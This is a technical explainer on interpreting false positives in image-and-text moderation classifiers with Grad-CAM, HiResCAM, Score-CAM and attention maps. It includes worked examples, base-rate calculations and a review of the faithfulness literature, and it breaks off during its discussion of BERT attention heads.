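# Explaining false positives in multimodal content classifiers with Grad-CAM and attention maps

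## Multimodal classifiers, false positives and what a map is meant to explain

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that processes an image and its text together and outputs one score per class, such as "hateful" and "not hateful". Social networks, marketplaces and advertising companies run these models on posts, listings and ads to find items that break their rules. A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags as violating. Depending on its settings, the platform's system may remove a flagged item at once, limit its reach or send it to a human reviewer.

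Automated mistakes of this kind can affect prominent accounts. In autumn 2026, Meta restricted the accounts of Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate, and each time blamed errors in its systems (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*).

Developers who want to know why a harmless post scored high often start with Grad-CAM and attention maps. A Grad-CAM map is a coarse heatmap of the image regions that raised the score for a chosen class. An attention map shows how much weight the text-processing part of the model gives each word when it updates another. People tend to read both as attributions, which show how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction, though researchers dispute whether attention maps can be read this way.

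### The two-branch design

The standard multimodal classifier has an image branch, a text branch and a fusion step that combines the two. In *Multimodal Detection of Fake Reviews Using BERT and ResNet-50*, Veluru, Erukude and Marella (2025) built a simple example that sorts customer reviews with photographs into fake and genuine. The same design would need only different labels to detect hate speech.

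Their image branch is ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN) with 50 layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter's pattern is present at each position. The grid of responses from one filter is a feature map. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and colours, while filters in later layers respond to textures and parts of objects and produce smaller grids. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 yields 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells each. The network then averages each map to a single number, which leaves a list of 2,048 numbers describing the picture. Averaging discards position, so Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from before this step.

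The text branch is BERT, a transformer. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer then updates each token's numbers with information from the other tokens, and the attention weights set how much each one contributes. BERT also puts a marker token at the start of the text. After the last layer, the marker's 768 numbers represent the whole review.

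The model fuses the two lists by joining them end to end. The resulting 2,816 numbers pass through a small network with 512 hidden units and two outputs, one for each class. Each output is a logit, the raw score before the model turns it into a probability. Veluru and colleagues measured 93.4% accuracy for the combined model, against 89.3% for BERT alone and 84.5% for ResNet-50 alone.

The gradient of a logit measures how much that logit would change if some number inside the network changed slightly. Training uses gradients of the model's error to adjust its weights. Grad-CAM applies the same calculation to the chosen logit to determine which feature maps mattered for it.

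Multimodal classifiers differ mostly in when they combine the image and the text. In late fusion, separate branches process each input, and the model combines only their final scores or summary vectors. In early fusion, image regions and text tokens enter one transformer together, so the processing of a word can draw on part of the image from the first layers onwards. Some researchers call joining two summary vectors "middle" fusion and reserve "late" for averaging two final scores. The timing matters for explanation because a model that averages two scores keeps the contributions of image and text separate, whereas an early-fusion model mixes them throughout.

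### Thresholds and base rates

The system turns the logit z into a probability, in the two-class case with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and flags the item if p exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violating posts but also flags more harmless ones. Published results can hide this trade-off. *TRACE*, a study of hateful memes (Koushik, Treharne and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the popular AUROC measure partly because that measure pools performance over all possible thresholds, while a deployed system has to use one.

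Even a good threshold produces many false positives when violations are rare. On a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 posts, 1% violate the rules. The classifier catches 90% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 19,800 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 28,800 |

This classifier labels nearly 98% of all posts correctly, but only 31% of its flags are correct. If the platform raised the threshold so that the classifier flagged only 0.5% of harmless posts and caught 70% of violations, it would produce 7,000 correct flags and 4,950 false ones. The share of correct flags would rise to 59%, but missed violations would rise from 1,000 to 3,000.

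Researchers disagree about which error is worse. Koushik and colleagues consider missing hateful memes far more serious than flagging harmless ones. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), working on misleading advertisements at Meta, take the opposite priority in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*. Their main measure is how well a system recognises legitimate ads, because a false positive blocks a paying customer. Both priorities seem reasonable in their own settings, and a platform that adopts either one still has to choose a threshold.

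Real figures on mistakes usually cover removals, which come after flags. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, and that less than 0.1% of all content was wrongly removed. These figures are consistent with the 31% in the example, because a reviewer can dismiss a false flag before the content is removed. Less than 0.1% can still be a large number of items, since Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of each hundred billion is 100 million.

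### The Hateful Memes dataset and its benign confounders

Much of the research on these classifiers uses the dataset from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), which contains 10,000 memes labelled hateful or not. The researchers started from more than a million images in public social media groups in the United States. Annotators rebuilt suitable memes by placing the original text over a licensed stock photograph with the same meaning. Other annotators then rated the results.

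The unusual part is the benign confounder, Kiela and colleagues' term for a minimal replacement image or text that turns a hateful meme into a harmless one. Their example is the sentence "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the meme a compliment, while changing the text instead to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes it a plain statement about an animal. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, a 2025 paper on hateful memes, gives a nastier case, in which a caption containing the word "blast" suggests an explosion when it appears over a picture of a man in traditional dress, but a good party when it appears over a picture of friends dancing.

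A model that has learned to treat one phrase or one type of picture as hateful will flag the confounders too. That cue is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it. Half the memes in the test set are hateful, and four fifths of the harmless ones are confounders, so most false positives on this benchmark are failures to interpret image and text together.

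Such failures were common in the early results. Trained annotators reached 84.7% accuracy. A text-only BERT reached 62.8%, and averaging its score with a ResNet-152's raised this to 63.2%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. The best early-fusion model reached 69.5%. In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) later built 100 image confounders and 100 text confounders of their own. Their models responded to changes in the text but tended to give the same prediction when only the image changed.

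Accuracy has since come close to the human figure. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a large vision-language model with 7 billion parameters for the task in stages and reached 83.5%. The same model got 63.4% without that training.

A model's score on Hateful Memes is not a reliable estimate of its performance on a live platform, though. Koushik and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, without training it for the task. It caught 82.4% of the hateful memes, and 69.8% of its flags were correct. Because half of the test set is hateful, these figures imply that it flagged about 36% of the harmless memes. If 1% of posts violated the rules and the error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be higher, because few ordinary posts are built to resemble hateful ones.

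It is also unclear how often everyday violations depend on a clash between picture and words. *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition on Arabic memes, measured the mismatch between image and text. The average was 0.236 for hateful memes and 0.238 for the rest, so the measure did not help to tell them apart. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, studied 1,500 social media videos and found that 89% of the risky ones showed signs of the risk in more than one of text, picture and sound. When several signs indicate the same thing, a classifier can do well without combining them, and its designers may not notice until it encounters a confounder.

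### What large vision-language models have changed

A large vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes each patch much as BERT processes a token. As of late 2026, these models are the most accurate, and the largest platforms use them. The older classifiers are now less common but still in use.

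TikTok's system is one example of using the two generations of model together. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared a fine-tuned vision-language model with a conventional multimodal classifier on 50,000 videos. The best F1 score, which balances missed violations against false flags, was 61.3 for the vision-language model and 36.8 for the conventional classifier. Running the larger model on every upload would have cost too much, so a first stage compares new videos with known risky ones and filters out 97.5% of the traffic. The vision-language model classifies only the rest, at 1.5% of the cost of full deployment.

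In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta promised to switch to newer systems only where they had consistently beaten the existing ones in its tests. By June, Meta planned to use large language models for most content and ad review, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). In September, Ahmed and colleagues still described classifiers that map raw content directly to a verdict as the dominant approach, but they include fine-tuned large models in that group, so their description is little evidence of how many CNN-plus-BERT systems remain. Researchers did continue to build such systems. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025), for instance, joins ResNet-50 to BERT and draws its heatmaps with a variant of Grad-CAM.

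Complaints about false positives have continued since the change of model. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the Guardian the new systems miss nuance and wrongly remove posts, particularly in languages other than English. Meta answered that its systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers when enforcing against violating content. Both claims could be true, since the average can improve while results get worse for some languages or communities.

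Much of the method for drawing maps still applies. Wang and colleagues restrict their model to a one-word answer and convert the logits of "Yes" and "No" into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_yes − z_no))). This is the same formula as before, with the difference between the logits in place of z, so there is still a single number to explain and a threshold to compare it with. Developers can compute Grad-CAM on a vision transformer by arranging the patches back into a grid and treating them as feature maps. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) uses the attention matrix of a fine-tuned large model to link each word of a meme to the image patches with the highest weights. These links also feed the system's final classifier. Both kinds of map require access to the model's internals, and a platform that rents a closed model through an API normally gets neither gradients nor attention weights.

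### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model relied on, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person who looks at it. A map can have either quality without the other, and a viewer can judge only plausibility from the map itself.

Veluru and colleagues note that fake reviews in their data often came with polished or stock photographs, and that their fake-review classifier learned to treat such pictures as a sign of fakery. Suppose the model flags a review by an honest customer who is a skilled photographer. A heatmap centred on the plate of food would look sensible but hide the cause, because polish is a property of the whole photograph. A ragged map with a bright patch on the blurred background might be closer to the truth, but most people would dismiss it as noise.

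In medical imaging, the two qualities are easily confused. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) treats heatmaps that fall on tumours as confirmation that the model focused on the relevant pathology. It also reports that models sometimes highlighted relevant areas and still gave the wrong answer, and concludes that Grad-CAM shows where a model focuses but not why it makes a decision. This should weaken the paper's first claim, because a heatmap in the expected place is weak evidence of sound reasoning if it also appears there when the model is wrong.

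Written explanations have the same problem. Xu and colleagues asked three people to rate their model's explanations of hateful memes from 1 to 5. With training, the average rating rose from 2.39 to 4.06 for persuasiveness and from 2.14 to 3.67 for soundness. These are useful improvements in plausibility, but they do not show what produced the verdict, especially as detection training teaches the model to give its label without a detailed explanation.

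Ahmed and colleagues try to get faithfulness from the design. One model writes a text summary of the ad and its landing page, and a second model classifies the ad using only the summary and the policy. Whatever influenced the second model must therefore have been in its input. This guarantee is limited, because the decision may have depended on one odd phrase in a long summary, and the summary may be wrong about the picture.

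### Three uses of a map

How much evidence a map needs depends on how it is used. A developer debugging the model needs the least, because they can rerun the model, change the image or the text, and collect hundreds of similar errors. The map only has to suggest where to look. If it misleads in one case out of three, the developer wastes some experiments, provided they run them and don't treat the map itself as the finding.

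A reviewer judging one post has little time and cannot rerun the model. The reviewer has to decide whether the post breaks a rule, while a faithful map shows only what raised the score. The map might help by exposing an irrelevant cause, such as the lettering on a T-shirt. It might equally draw attention to the one element that looks bad and lead the reviewer to confirm the error. Following the model's advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance. For this use, the map has to be faithful in the individual case, and there should be evidence that reviewers decide better with it than without it.

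Giving the user a reason is the most demanding use of a map, because the user may edit the post or base an appeal on that reason. The reason must be true of that post and connect to a rule, and a red area over a face does not connect to one. Where a person makes the final decision, as at Meta in appeals against disabled accounts, a map of the classifier's score explains only why the case came up for review. The platform should then give the user the reviewer's reason.

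## Computing a Grad-CAM map for the image branch

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) estimates how much each feature map in the image branch raises a chosen logit, then uses these estimates as weights to add the feature maps into one heatmap. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Grad-CAM* from an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks that average every feature map to one number and pass the averages directly to a single output layer. Because Grad-CAM uses gradients, it doesn't have this restriction, and a developer can apply it to an existing multimodal classifier without retraining.

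### The steps of the calculation

The developer runs the flagged post's image and text through the classifier together and stores the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. In the ResNet-50 branch described above, there are 2,048 of these maps, each a grid of 7 by 7 cells. A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j. Selvaraju and colleagues expect this layer to offer the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail. Using it leaves out the fine detail in earlier layers, except for what that detail contributed to the later features.

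Next, the developer chooses a logit, y. For a false positive, this is normally the logit of the class that triggered the flag, even if another class scored higher.

A backward pass then computes the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map:

g_k(i, j) = ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

This gives 100,352 gradients, which describe only small changes around the current input. A cell's gradient can be close to zero even if removing the cell entirely would change the verdict, for example when a later unit in the network has already reached its maximum output.

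Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each feature map over its Z cells (here 49) to get one weight per map:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j g_k(i, j)

The averaging discards position. If the classifier responds to a pattern only in the top left corner, α_k spreads that response evenly over the whole grid.

The weighted sum combines the feature maps cell by cell:

M(i, j) = Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j)

This step reduces 2,048 values per cell to one, so the map no longer shows which features contributed. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with two classifiers that used the same image features, one to distinguish cubes from balls and the other to distinguish red from blue. Their Grad-CAM maps for the same picture were nearly identical, since both covered the object. Similarly, a bright patch on a T-shirt does not show whether the classifier responded to the colour, the lettering or the shape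 of the body.

Grad-CAM then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map is L(i, j) = max(0, M(i, j)). Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted only the regions that support the class. Without it, the error rate in locating objects in ImageNet photographs rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This supports using the ReLU to locate objects, but someone investigating a false positive may also want to know which regions pushed the model towards "harmless", and the ReLU removes that evidence.

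Finally, software enlarges the 7 by 7 map to the size of the image by interpolation, rescales it so that the brightest point equals 1, and lays it over the picture in colour. The rescaling discards the absolute size of the values, so an image that added 0.1 to the logit can produce as bright a map as one that added 5. Even a post flagged entirely for its caption will usually have a bright patch somewhere in the picture.

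### A worked example

Suppose that the last convolutional layer has only two feature maps, each of 2 by 2 cells:

A₁ = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and A₂ = [[0, 3], [1, 0]]

Suppose also that the rest of the classifier computes the logit as twice the top-left cell of A₁ minus the top-right cell of A₂. The logit is then 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, and the other cells do not affect it.

The gradient for A₁ is 2 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.5. The gradient for A₂ is −1 in the top-right cell and 0 elsewhere, so its average is −0.25. The table includes HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell's value by that cell's gradient instead of the average.

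| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A₂ | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient for A₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for A₂ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM before ReLU | 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM map | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| HiResCAM before ReLU | 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Grad-CAM map shows the bottom-right cell at half the maximum brightness, although the logit does not depend on that cell. If the bottom-right value of A₁ were 10 instead of 1, the logit would still be 1, but that cell would be five times as bright as the cell the logit does depend on.

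The map also leaves the top-right cell dark, although that cell lowered the logit by 3, more than any other cell did. A viewer cannot distinguish it from a cell that had no effect. HiResCAM's final map has the same problem because it also ends with a ReLU. In either method, a developer can recover the missing evidence by saving the values from before the ReLU and plotting the negative ones in a second colour.

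### HiResCAM and the objection to averaging

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed the cell-by-cell calculation:

H(i, j) = Σ_k g_k(i, j) A_k(i, j)

They proved that it is exact for networks with a single fully connected layer directly after the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the logit is a weighted sum of all the cells plus a constant, and each cell's gradient is its weight, so the products of weight and value are the terms of the sum. In the example, 4 and −3 add up to the logit of 1, while Grad-CAM's four values add up to 0.5.

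Draelos and Carin trained two such networks on photographs of 20 kinds of object and measured how far each map was from the true contributions. HiResCAM's distance was zero by construction. Grad-CAM's average distance was above zero for every kind of object, ranging from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both in the same network. They also showed crowdworkers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had produced each map. For most kinds of object, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For pictures of sofas, they chose the Grad-CAM map as more focused in 80% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 13%. The less faithful maps thus looked more plausible, so appearance is a poor basis for choosing a method.

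Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the objection on networks that cannot use part of the image. They first analysed a simple untrained network with the connections to the lower half of its feature maps set to zero. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including the half that the network cannot use. They then trained a larger network on ImageNet with a similar block in place. The right class was among its five highest-scoring classes 87% of the time (top-5 accuracy), but Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of the blocked area. Most of the CAM variants they examined, though not HiResCAM, have the same flaw because they too apply one weight to a whole feature map.

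How much this matters for a multimodal classifier depends on what follows the last convolutional layer. The fake-review model of Veluru and colleagues passes only the average of each feature map to the fusion step, so every cell of a feature map has the same gradient:

g_k(i, j) = (1/Z) ∂y / ∂F_k, where F_k is the average of feature map k

Averaging 49 identical gradients loses no information, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map after rescaling. Draelos and Carin proved this for networks with one layer after the averaging step, and the same derivation holds for any fusion network that receives only the averages. The objection applies to models that pass on the whole grid as a list or let words attend to individual cells. A developer who is unsure can print the gradients of a few feature maps. If the gradients vary from cell to cell, HiResCAM is the safer choice.

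The map can be inexact even when the two methods agree. Draelos and Carin's proof covers a single fully connected layer, and they state that neither method has a guarantee when there are several. The proof therefore does not cover a fusion network with a hidden layer, even if the network averages the feature maps first. Selvaraju and colleagues describe their weights as a partial linear approximation of the layers that follow. They compared Grad-CAM with occlusion, which covers patches of the image and measures the change in the score, and found a rank correlation of 0.254 over 2,510 images. This is a weak correlation, though better than those of the older methods they tested.

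### Text, fusion and the choice of logit

In a multimodal classifier, the gradient passes from the logit back through the fusion step before it reaches the image branch, so the text can change the heatmap even when the image stays the same.

A fusion network with one hidden layer shows how. Let F be the list of averaged image features and t the list of numbers for the text. Each hidden unit m adds up its weighted inputs, applies a ReLU and contributes to the logit with a weight v_m:

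y = Σ_m v_m · max(0, u_m·F + w_m·t + b_m)

The gradient with respect to image feature F_k is the sum of v_m u_mk over the active hidden units, those whose input is above zero. The text term w_m·t helps determine which units are active, so a different caption can switch some on and others off, which changes the weights α_k and therefore the map. In the question-answering model that Selvaraju and colleagues examined, the effect is more direct because the fusion step multiplies the image features by the question features. The text has no effect on the map only when the model computes two separate scores and averages them.

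A Grad-CAM map is therefore valid only for the caption used to compute it. In the skunk example from the Hateful Memes dataset, the picture could have one map with the insulting caption and another with the factual one. In a model with separate branches, the feature maps would be the same in both cases, so any difference between the heatmaps would come from the Grad-CAM weights. Developers should store the exact text with each map. Some heatmap software is written for models that take only an image as input, and a developer who works around this by supplying a blank caption gets a map for a different post.

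Many moderation classifiers output a single logit z, where a high value means "violating". The standard map shows only what raised z. To see what lowered it, the developer reverses the sign of the gradients and repeats the calculation. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation. In the worked example, this second map is [[0, 0.75], [0.25, 0]]. It shows the negative evidence at top right, but it also highlights the bottom-left cell, which has no effect on the logit. The two maps need a common scale, because rescaling them separately would make weak evidence for "harmless" look as strong as the evidence against it.

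With two outputs, "hateful" and "not hateful", the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. If a face in the picture adds 3 to both logits, it does not change the probability, but it may still be the brightest region in the map for "hateful". Computing the map from the difference z_hateful − z_not removes this shared evidence. The gradient of the probability gives the same map, apart from a constant factor that disappears in the rescaling. If the model is extremely confident, however, that factor can be so small that rounding errors spoil the map, so the logit difference is the better target.

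### What a 7 by 7 grid can show

When a 7 by 7 map is computed for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels in total. This matches the estimate in *CAMERAS* (2021), a paper on sharper heatmaps, that deep feature maps can be about a thousandth of the size of the input. The smooth edges of the finished heatmap come from interpolation and add no information.

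The map's coarse grid is a serious limit for memes and product photographs. A single cell may contain a whole word of the caption and part of a face behind it, and the map cannot separate them. The same problem arises with small symbols on clothing. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed bicycles, probably because a 14 by 14 grid was too coarse for such thin objects.

Each cell also contains information from outside its own square, because every convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues blocked the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps, about 64% of the grid, but only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, were completely hidden from the network. The cells above the block had already taken in information from part of the blocked area. A bright cell is therefore evidence about a neighbourhood, and a developer who crops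 exactly to its edges may cut out the cause.

An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but usually a less useful map. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation became steadily worse in the shallower layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers but much more where the network shrank the grid, and before that point it failed to pick out the right object. A larger input image, if the model accepts one, also gives more cells, but it may change the classifier's score, so the developer has to check that the false positive still occurs at the new size.

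### Score-CAM, Finer-CAM and Fusion-CAM

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradients with trial runs. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, and uses it as a mask that darkens the image where the map's values are low. The model then scores the masked image, and the feature map's weight depends on how much higher this score is than the score of a black image. For a multimodal classifier, the developer would keep the caption fixed across runs.

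The argument for Score-CAM is that gradients can be misleading. They can vanish when a unit is saturated, and a large gradient does not always mean a large effect. In one example from the Score-CAM paper, which shows three feature maps, the map with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the score least when only the region it highlighted was kept. Score-CAM bases its weights on actual changes in the output, but it still applies one weight to each whole feature map, so HiResCAM's objection still applies.

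Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, kept the gradients and changed the quantity to explain. Their starting point was that a map for one bird species often covers the entire bird, because most of its features also count towards similar species. Finer-CAM explains the logit of the target class c minus a fraction γ of the logit of a similar class d, which changes the weights to:

α_k(c, d) = α_k(c) − γ α_k(d)

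With γ = 0, the method is ordinary Grad-CAM. The default γ is 0.6, and the method averages the result over the three most similar classes. The subtraction happens before the ReLU, so subtracting one finished heatmap from another does not give the same result.

For a two-class moderation model, γ = 1 gives the logit difference described above. The method is more useful when there are many classes. Suppose a marketplace classifier flags a kitchen knife as a weapon. The blade probably raises the logits of both "weapon" and "kitchenware", and an ordinary map would highlight the blade. Comparing the two classes might instead highlight the dark background or the hand holding the knife. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches text, by comparing two text prompts. Comparing "red epaulets" with "bird" located the red patches on a bird's wings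 better than using "red epaulets" alone.

*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two earlier approaches. "Fusion" here means merging heatmaps, not merging image and text. The method removes the weakest 10% of values from a Grad-CAM map and adds the rest to a Score-CAM map, weighting each map by how well the model recognises the class when given only the regions that map highlights. It then compares the result with the Score-CAM map pixel by pixel. Where the two agree, the final value is close to the higher one, and where they differ, it moves towards their average.

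The reported gains over Grad-CAM use two measures. Average drop is the percentage by which the class score falls when the model sees only the highlighted parts of the image, so lower is better. Relative confidence drop is the fall in confidence for the target class minus the fall for the most similar class when the brightest 5% of pixels are masked, so higher is better.

| Method | Measure and test | Grad-CAM | New method |
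|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | Average drop, ImageNet, VGG-16 | 47.8% | 31.5% |
| Finer-CAM | Relative confidence drop, Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 |
| Finer-CAM | Relative confidence drop, CUB-200 (birds) | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Fusion-CAM | Average drop, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 26.32% | 13.25% |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because the networks and masking details differ. Each measure also favours the method whose inventors used it. Score-CAM and Fusion-CAM choose their weights by masking the image and reading the score, which is also how average drop works. Finer-CAM looks for regions that separate two similar classes, and relative confidence drop gives better scores for finding such regions. A more neutral test removes pixels in order of brightness and tracks how quickly the model loses confidence. On this test, Finer-CAM was only slightly better than Grad-CAM on Birds-525 and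 no better on CUB-200. Fusion-CAM was slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, though it did better on the reverse test, which adds pixels.

None of these experiments used flagged posts or a classifier that combines an image with a caption. The gains are evidence that the methods work on photographs of objects, birds, cars and diseased leaves, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison on their own false positives.

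Computation time may decide which method to use in practice. Dekdegue and colleagues measured 0.028 seconds per ImageNet picture for Grad-CAM, about 4.0 seconds for Score-CAM and 4.2 seconds for Fusion-CAM. At those speeds, 1,000 false positives would take about half a minute with Grad-CAM and more than an hour with either of the others. A sensible procedure for a two-branch classifier is to compute Grad-CAM on the logit difference for every error and run Score-CAM on the few cases that seem worth a closer look. If the two maps disagree, the developer has reason to distrust both until a test on the input resolves the disagreement.

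### Moving Grad-CAM to vision transformers

Except in hybrid designs, a vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so the developer has to choose a substitute. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patch tokens. Many models also add a class token like BERT's. The usual adaptation drops the class token, arranges the patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, and treats each dimension of their vectors as one feature map. The formulas for the weights and the weighted sum stay the same.

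The result is harder to interpret than in a CNN. A convolutional filter responds to the same pattern everywhere in the image, so its feature map has a fairly stable meaning, whereas a single entry in a token's vector need not correspond to any one pattern. Self-attention also mixes information between all patches in every layer. By the later layers, a token's grid position still shows where its patch came from, but much of the evidence it holds may come from distant parts of the image.

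Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, identified six places in each transformer layer where researchers could take the "feature maps", including the tokens entering the attention step, the attention weights, the output of each attention head and several points in the processing that follows. So two papers can both report a Grad-CAM map even though one weighted token features and the other weighted attention. Wall and colleagues audited 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and found that most did not adequately explain their adaptation in mathematics or code, so readers often cannot reproduce the heatmap or tell what it measures.

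Computing Grad-CAM at the wrong point in a transformer can produce an empty map. Many transformer classifiers use only the marker token to classify the image. After the last layer's attention step, the patch tokens can no longer influence the marker token, so their gradients are exactly zero. Using the final layer's output, as is usual for CNNs, therefore gives a blank heatmap. Software commonly avoids this by using the tokens just before the last attention step. Large vision-language models usually pass the patch tokens to the language model, so the patch gradients do not vanish for this reason.

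Grad-CAM has a further restriction in models that combine image and text through cross-attention, where each word token collects information from the image patches. The layer's output has one row per word token, so its rows no longer correspond to places in the picture. Wall and colleagues conclude that the attention weights between words and patches are the clearest source for an image map in such a layer, because they still have one entry per patch.

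*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) reports another difficulty with the last layers. Li and colleagues created images in which the arrangement of a scene spells out a word. In one, the people and picnic mats on a beach form the word "die", and the accompanying text turns it into an encouragement to suicide. They drew what they call Grad-CAM maps for two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA1.5-7B, at different layers of the image encoder. In the highest layers the maps were nearly uniform. They described these maps as fully red and of limited use for interpretation, and showed layers 0, 10 and 20 instead.

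Token mixing or the way the researchers computed the map could make it nearly uniform, so a uniform map does not mean that the model ignored the image or used all of it equally. Li and colleagues describe averaging the attention over the output tokens but do not explain how the gradients were used. Wall and colleagues found similar gaps throughout the literature. The models were also asked what text the image contained, so the maps are weak evidence of how either model would decide whether a post is harmful.

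The observation shows that the last layer is not a safe default for these models. Developers may then be tempted to try several layers and keep the most convincing map, which selects for plausibility. They can reduce this risk by choosing the layer on a separate set of examples before looking at the false positives, or by showing the same few layers for every case.

Li and colleagues had better evidence than the heatmaps for concluding that the early layers matter. They retrained the early, middle and late parts of Qwen's image encoder separately on the camouflaged images. For words formed by the composition of a scene or by subtle changes in brightness, retraining the early layers alone worked almost as well as retraining the whole encoder, and far better than retraining the middle or late layers. For words built from objects such as shells, which part they retrained made little difference.

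## Visualising attention in the text branch, and the dispute over what it shows

An attention map of a caption shades the words using weights that the text branch has already computed. It needs almost no extra computation and gives one number per token. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether those numbers show which words drove a prediction.

### How self-attention works

Each layer of a transformer such as BERT contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of every token j:

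α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l / √d)

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Here d is the length of the key vectors, which is 64 in the standard version of BERT. The attention weight α_ij is the share of token j's value in the head's output for token i, and researchers say that i "attends" to j with this weight. The weights for each token i add up to 1. If the scaled products for three tokens are 0, 0 and 1.1, their exponentials are about 1, 1 and 3, and the weights are about 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

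The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the token's previous vector. This addition, called a residual connection, carries the old content forward alongside the new. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The attention weights therefore describe only one step of the calculation.

### The choices behind an attention map

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so one caption produces 144 tables of weights, each with a row and a column for every token. The developer has to reduce these tables to one number per word.

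Researchers usually visualise the row for the marker token at the start of the text (labelled CLS in most software), because the classifier uses only this token's final vector. In the last layer, no other row can affect the classifier's output. In earlier layers, the other rows matter too, because they affect the other tokens' vectors, which can feed into the CLS vector in later layers.

The simplest map, raw last-layer attention, averages the marker's row over the heads of the final layer. This row can be nearly uniform. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens each. In the last layer, the marker's attention had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. This BERT had not been trained for a specific task, and training for moderation may sharpen the pattern.

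Averaging over heads also combines heads that do different things. Clark and colleagues found one head in which words like "the" attended most to their noun in 94.3% of cases, and another in which direct objects attended most to their verb in 86.8%. A highlighted word in such a head may reflect grammar and have little to do with the classifier's decision. Showing a single head avoids the averaging but lets developers pick the one that fits what they expect. *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022), for example, shows attention maps from the four heads that best showed a link between slurs and image regions.

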